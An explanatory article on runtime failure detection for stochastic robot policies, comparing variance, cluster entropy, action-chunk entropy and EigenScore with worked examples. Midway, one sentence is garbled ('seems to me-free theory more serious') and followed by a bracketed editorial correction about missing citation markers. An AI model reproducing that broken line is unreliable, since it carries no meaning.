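# Detecting robot policy failures from disagreement among sampled actions

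## Why a robot policy gives different actions for the same input

Many of the learned programs that control robots are random, so running one twice on the same camera image produces two different movements. A monitor can use this randomness to detect failures while the robot works. At each decision, it samples several movements instead of one, measures how much they differ, and treats a large difference as a warning that the robot is about to fail at its task. Similarly, conflicting answers from a language model to the same question suggest that it is unsure. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for large robot models, took several scores from language-model research and tested them on robots.

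### Policies and action chunks

A policy is a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The policies discussed here learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded image resembles what the person did at that moment. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy trained this way. Its builders start with a vision-language model, already trained on many images and texts, and train it further to output movements, so that one network can follow many written instructions.

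VLAs are still unreliable. They can fail when an object's shape or position changes, the lighting differs, or the instruction is reworded (Agia 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues 2026) tested ten policies on physical two-armed robots, with ten trials of each of 18 tasks. The best, a VLA called π0.5, completed 12.8% of its 180 trials, while people steering the same robots by remote control completed every trial. The tasks are deliberately hard (plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs, taking LEGO apart), and results elsewhere are better. On the leaderboard of RoboLab, a simulation benchmark from NVIDIA, π0.5 reaches 28.0%, the best VLA 49.2%, and a system built around a language-model agent 86.0%.

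Most current policies output more than one movement at a time. They output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out only the first part of it, takes a new image, and the policy predicts a fresh chunk from there. With chunks of eight timesteps, of which the robot executes four, the start of an attempt looks like this:

| New image at timestep | Timesteps in the chunk | Timesteps executed | Timesteps the previous chunk also covered |
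|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–7 | 0–3 | none |
| 4 | 4–11 | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| 8 | 8–15 | 8–11 | 8–11 |

The policy thus predicts timesteps 4 to 7 twice, once from the old image and once from the new one, and the robot carries out only the later prediction. Real chunks can be much longer. The VLA in *π0* (2024) predicts 50 actions at once. OpenVLA, an older VLA that many of the experiments use, predicts only one timestep at a time, so its successive predictions never overlap.

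One complete attempt at a task, from the first image to success or failure, is a rollout.

### Where the randomness enters

An action sample is one chunk drawn at random from the policy for a given observation, and K is the number of samples drawn at one decision. The robot needs only one sample to act, and the others are for comparison. The image, the instruction and the network's weights stay the same across samples. Only the random numbers change, and where the policy uses them depends on how it produces movements.

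OpenVLA produces them as a language model produces text. As *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, its builders divided the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. One timestep takes seven tokens, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. For every token the network computes a score z for each candidate, and a formula with a setting T, the temperature, turns the scores into probabilities:

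p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose a policy chooses between two bins with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring bin has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. That limit is greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding gives K identical samples, so any measure of their disagreement is zero whatever the robot is doing. The method therefore requires sampling at a temperature above zero. The amount of scatter then depends partly on the chosen temperature, so a threshold tuned at one temperature is of little use at another.

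The VLA π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but compressed ones. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how a discrete cosine transform first rewrites the movements as a set of frequencies, and byte-pair encoding then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. Each token represents a piece of the compressed chunk rather than one direction of motion at one moment, so sampling one different token can change much of the movement.

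Diffusion policies work without tokens. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced the design, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a usable chunk by removing a little of the noise at a time. Generation starts from a chunk A filled with random numbers from a bell curve. At each step j the program applies an update, which *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) gives in this form:

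new A = α · (A − γ · ε(O, A, j) + fresh noise)

Here O is the observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise still in the chunk, and α and γ are constants that set the step size. The randomness comes from the starting chunk and the fresh noise added at every step.

Flow matching, the method used by π0 and π0.5, also starts from noise but adds none during generation. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk with noise in proportions τ and 1 − τ, and the network learns the direction from the noise towards the demonstration. To generate a chunk, the program draws pure noise at τ = 0 and follows the learned direction in small steps until τ = 1 (*ACG*, 2025). The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same image with the same starting noise always gives the same chunk.

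For example, suppose a kitchen robot is told to put a mug in the sink, and a milk carton stands in the way. The whole chunk can be reduced to one number, −1 for passing the carton on the left and +1 for passing it on the right. If the demonstrations contain both equally often, a perfectly trained flow carries every negative starting number to −1 and every positive one to +1. Half the samples then go left, half go right, and none goes through the carton.

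Not every policy has this randomness. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor of OpenVLA, has what *Physical AI* (2026) calls a regression head, which computes one chunk of continuous movements directly. Running it again on the same input gives the same chunk, so there is no disagreement to measure. Some newer designs may have the same problem. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the starting noise of a flow with the actions the robot has just executed, so repeated runs will give the same result unless something random goes into that starting point.

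### Two reasons for a spread

The robot in front of the milk carton has two good options, and its samples should show both. Having several good ways to act in the same situation is called multimodality. It is common in demonstrations, because people solve the same problem in different ways, and it is a large part of why robotics moved to random policies. A network trained by plain regression on squared error outputs the average of the demonstrated actions. For the carton, the average of −1 and +1 is 0, which sends the robot straight into it. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) identifies this averaging as the weakness of older imitation methods that diffusion policies remove.

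This kind of spread is aleatoric uncertainty because it reflects real variety in the demonstrations. More demonstrations would not remove it, since the new ones would also go left and right. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give other examples in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, such as choosing which object to pick up first or whether to grasp it from the side or from above. They point out that this uncertainty can be temporarily high in successful rollouts.

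If the mug is replaced with a glass jug lying on its side, and none of the demonstrations contained a jug, one sample might reach for the handle, another for the rim, and a third might stop short of the jug and close the gripper on air. This is epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the policy hasn't learned what to do. More demonstrations would help here, provided they included jugs.

The jug is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which the policy was trained. Policies perform worse in OOD conditions. In the simulation benchmark *X2Real* (2026), one policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in training. But the policy still succeeded in about a third of its attempts, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar image would stop many of these. This is a reason to look at the policy's proposed actions, which would ideally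 show when it can handle an unfamiliar object like the jug.

The hypothesis being tested is that if a policy has not learned what to do, its sampled actions will vary widely. *SAFE* suggests that uncertainty in the actions may indicate that the policy lacks the ability to solve the task, and that this uncertainty would then correlate with failure.

In the milk carton example, left and right are both good options, so a score that reacts to any spread among the sampled actions will rise even though nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues argue that good options are usually separate from one another, so in a healthy rollout each sample should clearly belong to one of them, with little in between. Whether a score can use this separation depends on how it measures disagreement. Variance, for instance, depends on the distance between left and right, while cluster entropy depends on how the samples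 divide into groups.

The other weak point seems to me-free theory more serious.

[Correction: the line just above is garbled and should read "The other weak point is more serious." The mentions of *SAFE* and of Römer and colleagues in the two paragraphs before it also lack their markers, S15 and S17. The section continues from the corrected line.]

Training compares the network's output with demonstrations only on the images that people recorded. None of those images showed the jug, so nothing in training forces the sampled actions to differ for it. The samples may scatter, or they may all reach for where a mug's handle would be, even though the jug's handle is elsewhere. Standard methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty get around this by training several networks and comparing them, but Agia notes that such methods can require a lot of computation or be a poor fit for diffusion policies.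 Repeated samples from one network show only how wide that network's own distribution is, and experiments have to establish how well this width tracks epistemic uncertainty.

### From disagreement to an alarm

At each decision, the monitor computes a failure score, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely. It may use only what has been seen and sampled so far. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, backs up or waits for a person to take over. Researchers often set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past successful rollouts to limit false alarms.

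A monitor predicts a failure if it raises an alarm while the robot's hand is still wavering in front of the carton, in time to save the milk. If the alarm comes after the robot has knocked over the milk, the monitor has only detected the failure, though the alarm may still prevent further damage. Agia states that his monitor detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them, whereas Römer and colleagues do aim to predict them. For *SAFE*, people marked by hand when each failed rollout went wrong, so researchers can check whether an alarm came before the failure.

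### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises no alarm. If 40 of 100 rollouts fail and the monitor flags 30 of the failures and 12 of the 60 successes, the true positive rate is 75% and the true negative rate is 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, here 77.5%.

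A useless monitor can have high accuracy if most rollouts succeed. In *SAFE*'s experiments, π0 succeeded in 85.2% of its rollouts on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 85.2% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

ROC-AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, so random guessing gives 50%. If failed rollouts score 3 and 5 and successful ones score 1 and 4, the failed rollout scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives 75%. *SAFE* uses the highest score reached during a rollout as the rollout's score, since crossing the threshold once is enough to raise an alarm.

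Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout, often given as a fraction of the time allowed. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as a detection time of 1, while Römer and colleagues leave missed failures out of the average, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. An early alarm means little on its own, because a monitor that flags every rollout at the first timestep has a perfect detection time. Römer and colleagues therefore also use timestep-wise accuracy, in which a correct alarm after 30% of the allowed time counts as 0.7 instead of 1.

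Rollout length can distort the other measures too. The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit, so a score that only counted timesteps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest before comparing their scores.

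## Variance and cluster entropy of repeated action samples

The monitor computes a failure score from K action samples, and ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy and detection time are all calculated from that score. The score can be the variance of the samples, which measures how far apart they lie, or their cluster entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread across groups. The two methods can rank the same situations in opposite order.

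Take the robot that has to carry a mug past a milk carton. The carton stands at 0 cm, and the monitor looks at one coordinate only, the sideways position at which the hand will pass it. The monitor draws ten samples and might get any of these sets:

| Set | Sampled positions (cm) | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| A | five at −10, five at +10 | pass the carton on the left or the right |
| B | −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | anything from a narrow pass to a head-on collision |
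| C | all ten at 0 | hit the carton every time |

Only the policy in A is working properly. In B the two routes have blurred together, and several samples go through the carton. In C the samples all make the same mistake, so every measure of disagreement is zero. A useful score should at least be higher for B than for A.

### Total variance

An action sample is a list of numbers. If a chunk has 8 timesteps and each timestep has 7 numbers (three for the hand's translation, three for its rotation and one for the gripper), the list has 56 entries. To get the total variance, the program computes the variance of the K values at each entry and adds up the 56 results. *SAFE* defines it as

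total variance = trace(cov(A))

where cov(A) is the covariance matrix of the samples. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each entry, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. The same quantity is the average squared distance of the samples from their mean:

total variance = (1/K) · Σ ‖A(k) − mean‖²

In A, every sample lies 10 cm from the mean, so the variance is 100 cm². In B, the squared distances are 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1, each occurring twice, and they average 33 cm². (Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 111 and 37 and leaves the order unchanged.)

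By this measure, the healthy set has a failure score three times as high as the confused one. The mean of A is 0 cm, the middle of the carton, so all ten samples count as far off even though each is exactly on a good route. Römer and colleagues reject variance as a failure score for this reason. However, the problem only arises when a task has several good routes, and in the experiments in *SAFE*, total variance did slightly better on average than cluster entropy.

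Because the trace is a sum, it splits into translation, rotation and gripper parts, and *SAFE* also tests each part as a separate score. A second weakness of the trace is that these parts have different units. Suppose a policy outputs positions in metres and a gripper command of −1 or +1. If the sampled positions have a standard deviation of 2 cm, their variance is 0.0004. If half the samples open the gripper and half close it, the gripper variance is 1, which is 2,500 times as large. With positions in centimetres, the same samples have a position variance of 4, so position contributes more to the trace than the gripper does.

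In *SAFE*, the gripper probably accounts for nearly all of the total variance when π0 is tested on the LIBERO tasks. The ROC-AUCs of total variance and gripper variance differ by only 0.01 percentage points, while translation variance alone performs close to chance. Total variance would then mostly measure whether the samples agree on opening or closing the gripper.

A score that consists mainly of gripper variance can raise false alarms when samples differ only in timing. Suppose all ten samples close the gripper on the mug, but some close it two timesteps earlier than others. The variance jumps during those two timesteps because the gripper is closed in some samples and open in others, even though every sample would pick up the mug.

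Dividing each coordinate by its range in the training data removes the dependence on units. It also fixes how many degrees of rotation count as much as one centimetre of movement, but the right number is surely different for pouring milk and pushing a box.

### Semantic entropy in language models

Entropy avoids distances between groups altogether. If a share p(c) of the samples falls into group c, the entropy in bits is

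H = −Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)

Cluster entropy is 0 bits for one group, 1 bit for two equal groups and 2 bits for four equal groups. It doesn't depend on the distance between groups, so Set A has 1 bit whether its two routes are 20 cm or two metres apart. The difficult part is deciding which samples belong in the same group.

The idea behind the robot scores comes from work on language models. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) wanted to know when a model's answer to a question was likely to be wrong. Measuring the entropy of the sampled answers doesn't work well, because a model can word one answer in many ways. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 (using natural logarithms). Merging the first two into one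 group with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. This is the semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings instead of wordings.

Their program draws ten answers per question and compares them in pairs, using a smaller language model to test whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, the program puts them in the same group. To check the grouping, the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the program's classifications were 92.7% correct on one question set and 95.5% correct on another. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the answering model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

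Kuhn and colleagues separated right from wrong answers best when the model generated them at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety to measure, and higher ones made the answers worse. The same trade-off should exist for policies such as OpenVLA that sample actions as tokens.

Kuhn and colleagues calculated the probability of each group from the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that uses only the fraction of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers fall into a group, its probability is 0.7. This discrete semantic entropy worked about as well as the original. It is also the version that suits robots, because diffusion and flow-matching policies produce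 chunks without giving their probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues also give an example of incorrect grouping. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Both answers are right, but the program put them into separate groups, and the resulting entropy was high enough to flag the answer as unreliable.

Later work has mostly tried to make the grouping less rigid or reduce the computation the method needs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) discusses two successors, kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbor entropy, which use degrees of similarity between answers. Both detect wrong answers better than the original, but they add settings to choose, and their scores are harder to interpret. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Han, Kossen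 and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by using simple classifiers on a model's internal representations.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, while Farquhar and colleagues do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters for a robot because even a perfect policy in front of the milk carton has an entropy of 1 bit, solely from the choice between left and right. Good alternatives therefore still raise entropy, though less than they raise variance. Entropy can detect failures only if sampled actions form a few clear groups in healthy situations and many groups in failing ones.

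### Cluster entropy for robot actions

Movements don't imply one another as sentences do, so the robot version needs another test of sameness. *SAFE* uses closeness. At each decision the program draws ten action samples, sorts them into clusters and computes the entropy of the cluster labels. The clustering is agglomerative, which means that it builds clusters up by merging:

1. Each of the ten samples starts as its own cluster.
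2. The program computes a distance between every pair of clusters and merges the closest pair.
3. It repeats this until the closest remaining pair is further apart than a threshold δ.

The distance comes from Ward's method, which merges the pair of clusters whose union adds the least to the squared distances within clusters. In common software, the Ward distance between clusters of n and m samples is

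√(2nm / (n + m)) × the distance between the cluster centres

For two single samples this is the ordinary distance. For larger clusters the factor grows, so big clusters merge less readily than small ones.

In set A, the five samples at −10 cm coincide and merge immediately, as do the five at +10 cm. The Ward distance between the two clusters is √5 × 20, or about 45 cm, so with any threshold δ below that, A keeps both clusters and scores 1 bit. In B, the confused set, neighbouring samples are 2 cm apart. With δ = 1 cm nothing merges, and ten clusters of one sample each give log2 10 = 3.32 bits, the highest possible score. With δ = 30 cm everything merges, because the last merge happens at about 22 cm, and B scores 0, the lowest possible.

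*SAFE* sets the threshold by grid search, trying a list of values and keeping the one with the best ROC-AUC. The best thresholds were 0.01 for OpenVLA, 0.2 for π0-FAST and 1 for a reimplementation of π0 in another simulator, SimplerEnv, so a threshold found for one policy doesn't carry over to another. Part of this hundredfold difference may come from chunk length, since OpenVLA predicts one timestep at a time and distances between lists of numbers tend to grow with the length of the lists.

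In principle, cluster entropy needs no examples of failure, because it only compares the policy's samples with each other. The threshold search also removes this advantage, because the researchers needed rollouts that people or a simulator had already marked as failed or successful to compute the ROC-AUC for each threshold. For a new robot in a kitchen, somebody would have to collect failures or guess the threshold.

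Closeness is also a rougher test than implication because it isn't transitive. With language, if answer 1 means the same as answer 2, and answer 2 the same as answer 3, all three belong together. Kuhn and colleagues use this to save work by comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. In B, every sample is 2 cm from its neighbour, but the two ends are 18 cm apart, on opposite sides of the carton. Any rule for dividing such a spread into groups is somewhat arbitrary.

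Distance is also a poor measure of how much the consequences of two actions differ. A difference of 1 cm can determine whether the fingers close on the mug's handle or beside it, while two routes through empty air can differ by 20 cm and be equally good. The clustering also has the same problem with units, because it uses distances between whole actions. If the gripper command is −1 or +1, a sample with the opposite command at a single timestep is at least 2 away from the others. This exceeds all three thresholds above, so the sample is put in a different cluster no matter how closely the arm movements agree.

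### Action-chunk entropy

Römer and colleagues developed another entropy score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), which uses bins instead of clusters. It is one half of FIPER, their failure predictor, whose other half checks whether the camera images look unfamiliar. FIPER adds up ACE over recent decisions before comparing it with a threshold. For a single decision, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the robot is put to work, the program goes through a set of successful rollouts and finds the range R of each coordinate, the difference between its largest and smallest value.
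2. It sets the bin width for that coordinate to α · R, where α is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.
3. At each decision, the program draws K samples and takes one future timestep at a time. For each coordinate it divides the stretch between the smallest and the largest sampled value into bins. The number of bins is (largest − smallest) / (α · R), rounded up.
4. The bins of the different coordinates together form box-shaped cells. The program counts the share p of samples in each cell and computes the entropy of these shares.
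5. It adds up the entropies of all H timesteps in the chunk.

As a formula,

ACE = Σ E(i), summed over the timesteps i = 0 to H − 1

E(i) = −Σ p(i, c) · log2 p(i, c), summed over the cells c

For example, suppose the hand's position ranged over 60 cm in each direction during the successful rollouts, and α is 0.05. The bins are then 3 cm wide. If the samples for one timestep spread over 12 cm sideways, 5 cm forwards and 2 cm in height, those directions get 4, 2 and 1 bins, which makes 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 cells.

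Setting the bin width as a fraction of the range R makes the entropy independent of the units, since changing from metres to centimetres scales R and the samples equally. It also makes the tolerance depend on the size of the task. With 3 cm bins, samples that all lie within 3 cm of one another in every direction share one cell and have zero entropy. That seems reasonable for carrying a mug across a table but not for plugging in a charger, where a few millimetres may separate success from failure.

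Treating timesteps separately greatly reduces the number of cells. With 8 cells per timestep and 8 timesteps, a single histogram over whole chunks would have 8⁸, or about 17 million, cells, while eight separate histograms have 64 in total. In two of the FIPER tasks, the program draws only 32 samples per decision. In the single histogram, these would usually all land in different cells, so the entropy would be close to its maximum whether or not the policy was failing. Römer and colleagues add that samples for the same timestep tend to lie close together, which keeps the number of cells small.

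This simplification changes what the score measures. Passing the carton on the left or the right is a single decision with 1 bit of entropy. But if the samples stay 20 cm apart for all 8 timesteps, ACE adds that bit eight times, for a score of 8. If the routes separate only halfway through the chunk, the score is 4. A healthy policy's score can therefore rise as the robot approaches a fork, because more of the chunk lies beyond the fork.

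ACE also ignores how each sample's actions connect from one timestep to the next. Suppose that under one policy, half the samples stay on the left throughout and half stay on the right. Under a second policy, every sample jumps between left and right at random from timestep to timestep, with half of them on each side at any moment. Each timestep has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, so ACE is 8 for both, although only the first policy is suitable for carrying a mug.

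ACE uses only the position of the end-effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. If a policy outputs joint movements, ACE first calculates where they would move the gripper. Römer and colleagues use position because it takes less computation and because disagreement about where the gripper should go is easy to interpret, whereas disagreement about joint velocities may have no bearing on the task. They found no improvement from including the gripper's orientation.

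Leaving out the gripper avoids false alarms from samples that close it a moment apart, but it also misses disagreement about whether to close it at all. If all samples move the hand to the mug but only half close the gripper, ACE is zero. Total variance as computed for π0, which seems to consist mostly of gripper disagreement, would be high. The two scores cover different parts of the action as well as using different mathematics, so a difference in their results may not be due to the choice between variance and entropy.

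With one coordinate and one timestep, the three sets of samples score as follows:

| Score | A: two routes | B: smear | C: same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (cm²) | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Entropy with 1 cm bins (bits) | 1 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Entropy with 10 cm bins (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy with Ward clusters, δ = 1 cm (bits) | 1 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Entropy with Ward clusters, δ = 30 cm (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

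With 1 cm bins, entropy is correctly much higher for the smear (B) than for the two clean routes (A). With 10 cm bins, B's five samples on the left fall into one bin and its five on the right into another. B then has the same entropy as A, even though some of its samples run into the carton.

Bins can also be too small. Real samples never coincide exactly, so a realistic version of A would have some jitter, with samples at, say, −11, −10.5, −10, −9.5 and −9 cm and their mirror images on the right. All ten still pass the carton safely. But with bins 0.4 cm wide, each sample falls in its own bin, and the set scores 3.32 bits, the same as B. The bins have to be wider than the harmless jitter around one route and narrower than the gaps between routes. Both sizes vary between tasks and can vary within one rollout, for instance when the robot crosses open space and then reaches into a full sink.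 ACE, however, uses the same bin width for the whole rollout.

Even well-chosen bins don't remove aleatoric uncertainty from the score. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that if the demonstrations vary a lot, ACE will also be high in the successful rollouts used to set the alarm threshold. The threshold then rises, and the monitor misses more failures.

### What ten samples can show

K samples can occupy at most K groups, so their entropy can't exceed log2 K. The maximum is 3.32 bits for ten samples, 5 for 32 and 8 for 256. ACE adds up the entropies of the H timesteps in a chunk, so its maximum is H · log2 K. This is 40 bits for the FIPER tasks with 32 samples and chunks of 8 timesteps, and 128 bits for another FIPER task with 256 samples and chunks of 16. Raw ACE values from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

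Cluster entropy stops increasing once every sample has its own group, however far apart the samples are. If the samples of B spread over 180 cm instead of 18 cm, their variance would rise a hundredfold, but with 1 cm bins their entropy would stay at 3.32 bits. Ten samples can also form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so cluster entropy with K = 10 has at most 42 possible values, and many decisions will have the same entropy.

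Entropy estimated from counts is too low on average. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the missing mass, which is the total probability of the clusters that do not appear in the sample. Suppose a policy passes the carton on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.47 bits, but if ten actions are sampled, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all of them go left and the estimate is zero.

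The error grows with the number of options. For options that are all equally likely, ten samples give these results on average:

| Equally likely options | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate from ten samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 3.23 |

The estimate is therefore nearly right for a policy that splits its actions between two routes, but less than half the true value for one that scatters them over a hundred. Going from 10 options to 100 should raise the estimate by 3.32 bits but raises it by only 0.68, so the policy with 100 options looks only slightly more uncertain than the one with 10.

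McCabe and colleagues found the same bias in semantic entropy. Estimates from ten answers, the usual number, were on average lower than a reference value from 100 answers.

Variance doesn't have this problem, since dividing by K − 1 instead of K removes its bias exactly. McCabe and Huang point out that no such remedy exists for entropy, because no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. There are partial corrections. A common one estimates how much of the probability the sample has covered:

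coverage = 1 − (number of groups with exactly one sample) / K

When many groups contain only one sample, this suggests that other groups remain unseen, so the program raises its entropy estimate. For the two routes of A, no group has only one sample, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy stays at 1 bit. For B with 1 cm bins, each of the ten groups has one sample, so the estimated coverage is zero and the usual correction formula gives zero divided by zero. The formula therefore fails on the kind of scatter that a failure monitor needs to detect.

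Newer corrections avoid the breakdown. When no two sampled answers share a meaning, McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of possible meanings from how similar the answers are. On a set of biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate by more than half for all five language models they tested. McCabe and Huang estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen groups, by finding the value that ten samples would be expected to miss if that value were correct. In simulations with 72 distributions and ten samples each, their method had the lowest average error of the methods compared whenever there were more groups than samples. However, the estimators with the least bias tend to vary most from one set of samples to the next.

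ACE uses plain counts without a correction, and *SAFE* mentions none for cluster entropy. This matters less than it may seem for an alarm, because the monitor only needs to rank decisions, and a threshold set with ten samples per decision already includes the bias of ten samples. But the threshold is calibrated for that number of samples. If an engineer later raises K from 10 to 50 to get steadier scores, the entropy of a scattered policy will rise in healthy and failing rollouts alike, and the old threshold will produce more false alarms.

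## EigenScore and other scores from the covariance spectrum

Some scores use the spectrum of the samples' covariance matrix, which is the set of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures the spread of the samples along one of several perpendicular directions. These scores take the direction of the spread into account, which total variance does not, and they don't need cluster entropy's rule for deciding which samples belong together. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of them, EigenScore, to detect wrong answers from language models.

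### How EigenScore works

Semantic entropy compares the texts of sampled answers, usually with the help of a second language model. EigenScore compares hidden states of the model that wrote them. A hidden state is the list of d numbers that one layer of a network computes for one token. The calculation has five steps:

1. The model generates K answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 0.5.
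2. For each answer, the program takes the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer, which gives K vectors.
3. From each vector, it subtracts the average of that vector's own d entries.
4. It computes the dot product of every pair of vectors and puts the results into a K × K matrix C.
5. It adds a small constant α, set to 0.001, to each diagonal entry and averages the logarithms of the K eigenvalues λ.

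The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so the score can be written in two ways:

EigenScore = (1/K) · log det(C + α·I) = (1/K) · (log λ(1) + … + log λ(K))

Without α, two identical answers would make one eigenvalue zero, and its logarithm would be minus infinity.

Take K = 3, and suppose that each vector has length 1 after step 3. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| The three vectors | Eigenvalues, including α | EigenScore |
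|---|---|---|
| all identical | 3.001, 0.001, 0.001 | −4.24 |
| two identical, one at right angles to them | 2.001, 1.001, 0.001 | −2.07 |
| all at right angles to one another | 1.001, 1.001, 1.001 | 0.00 |

When the samples agree, α determines nearly the whole score. In the first row, the three logarithms are 1.10, −6.91 and −6.91, and the last two come from α alone. If α were one millionth, the first row's score would fall to −8.84, while the last row's would stay at about 0.

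The constant also hides small disagreements. If two of three vectors are identical and the third is 1° away from them, the score is only 0.06 higher than for three identical vectors. At 10°, it is 1.0 higher.

Chen and colleagues report the eigenvalues for several real questions. Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" all ten times, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.24, the other nine were 0.001, and the score was −2.63. A question that the model answered correctly ten times in the same words had the same score. Like variance and cluster entropy, EigenScore can't detect a mistake that all samples share.

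EigenScore works better when answers differ only in wording. When asked from whom the United States won its independence, the model gave a mixture of "britain", "england" and "great britain". Only three eigenvalues exceeded 0.001, and the second largest was just 0.28. The score of −2.23 was below the alarm threshold of −1.74, so EigenScore correctly accepted the answer, while the four other detectors in the comparison rejected it.

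These printed scores use base-10 logarithms, since natural logarithms would turn −2.63 into −6.05. Implementations also differ in other ways. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, takes the vectors from the final layer, subtracts the mean of the K vectors from each, and doesn't divide by K. Subtracting the mean across samples always leaves at least one eigenvalue at α. With this change alone, the three scores in the table become −6.91, −4.51 and −2.30. The order is the same, but a threshold from one implementation can't be used in another.

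### The log-determinant and the trace

The trace of INSIDE's original matrix is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, which is 3 in every row of the table, so it doesn't measure disagreement. After the mean across samples is subtracted, the trace equals K times the total variance and can be meaningfully compared with the log-determinant. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms.

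Suppose ten samples have squared distances from their mean that add up to 9. If all the samples lie along one line, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 9, and the average logarithm is −6.00 with α = 0.001. If they spread equally in nine directions, there are nine eigenvalues of 1, and the average is −0.69. The trace is 9 in both cases because it measures only the total spread. In the first case, making the eigenvalue a hundred times as large would raise the average logarithm only to −5.54. The log-determinant thus increases much more when disagreement spreads over many directions than when it grows along one.

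This could help a robot that has two good routes past a milk carton. With only one coordinate, though, it makes no difference, because the only eigenvalue is the variance. Samples split between the two good routes (variance 100 cm²) still score higher than samples spread across the carton (33 cm²).

Now let the chunk contain the hand's sideways position at eight timesteps, and let every position have a random jitter of 1 cm. In the first two cases below, each sample keeps to its own side or offset throughout the chunk. In the third, each position varies independently of the others. Leaving out α and sampling error, the scores are:

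| Samples | Eigenvalues (cm²) | Trace | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| two tight routes | 801, and seven of 1 | 808 | 6.7 |
| a smear between the routes | 265, and seven of 1 | 272 | 5.6 |
| independent scatter | eight of 10 | 80 | 18.4 |

The scatter has a tenth of the trace of the two routes but a much higher log-determinant, so the log-determinant correctly ranks it as the more likely failure. The smear still ranks below the two good routes, even though some of its samples run into the carton. A covariance matrix doesn't show whether the space between the extremes is empty or full. The log-determinant therefore handles multimodality only when a confused policy scatters its samples in more directions than a healthy one does. This difference shrinks when there are more good options, since four tight routes can span three directions instead of one.

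Chen and colleagues justify the log-determinant as a measure of entropy. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in any number of dimensions), it equals twice the entropy plus a constant. But when the sampled actions cluster tightly around two routes, their distribution is not Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same covariance would put many samples between the routes, so the log-determinant overstates the policy's uncertainty.

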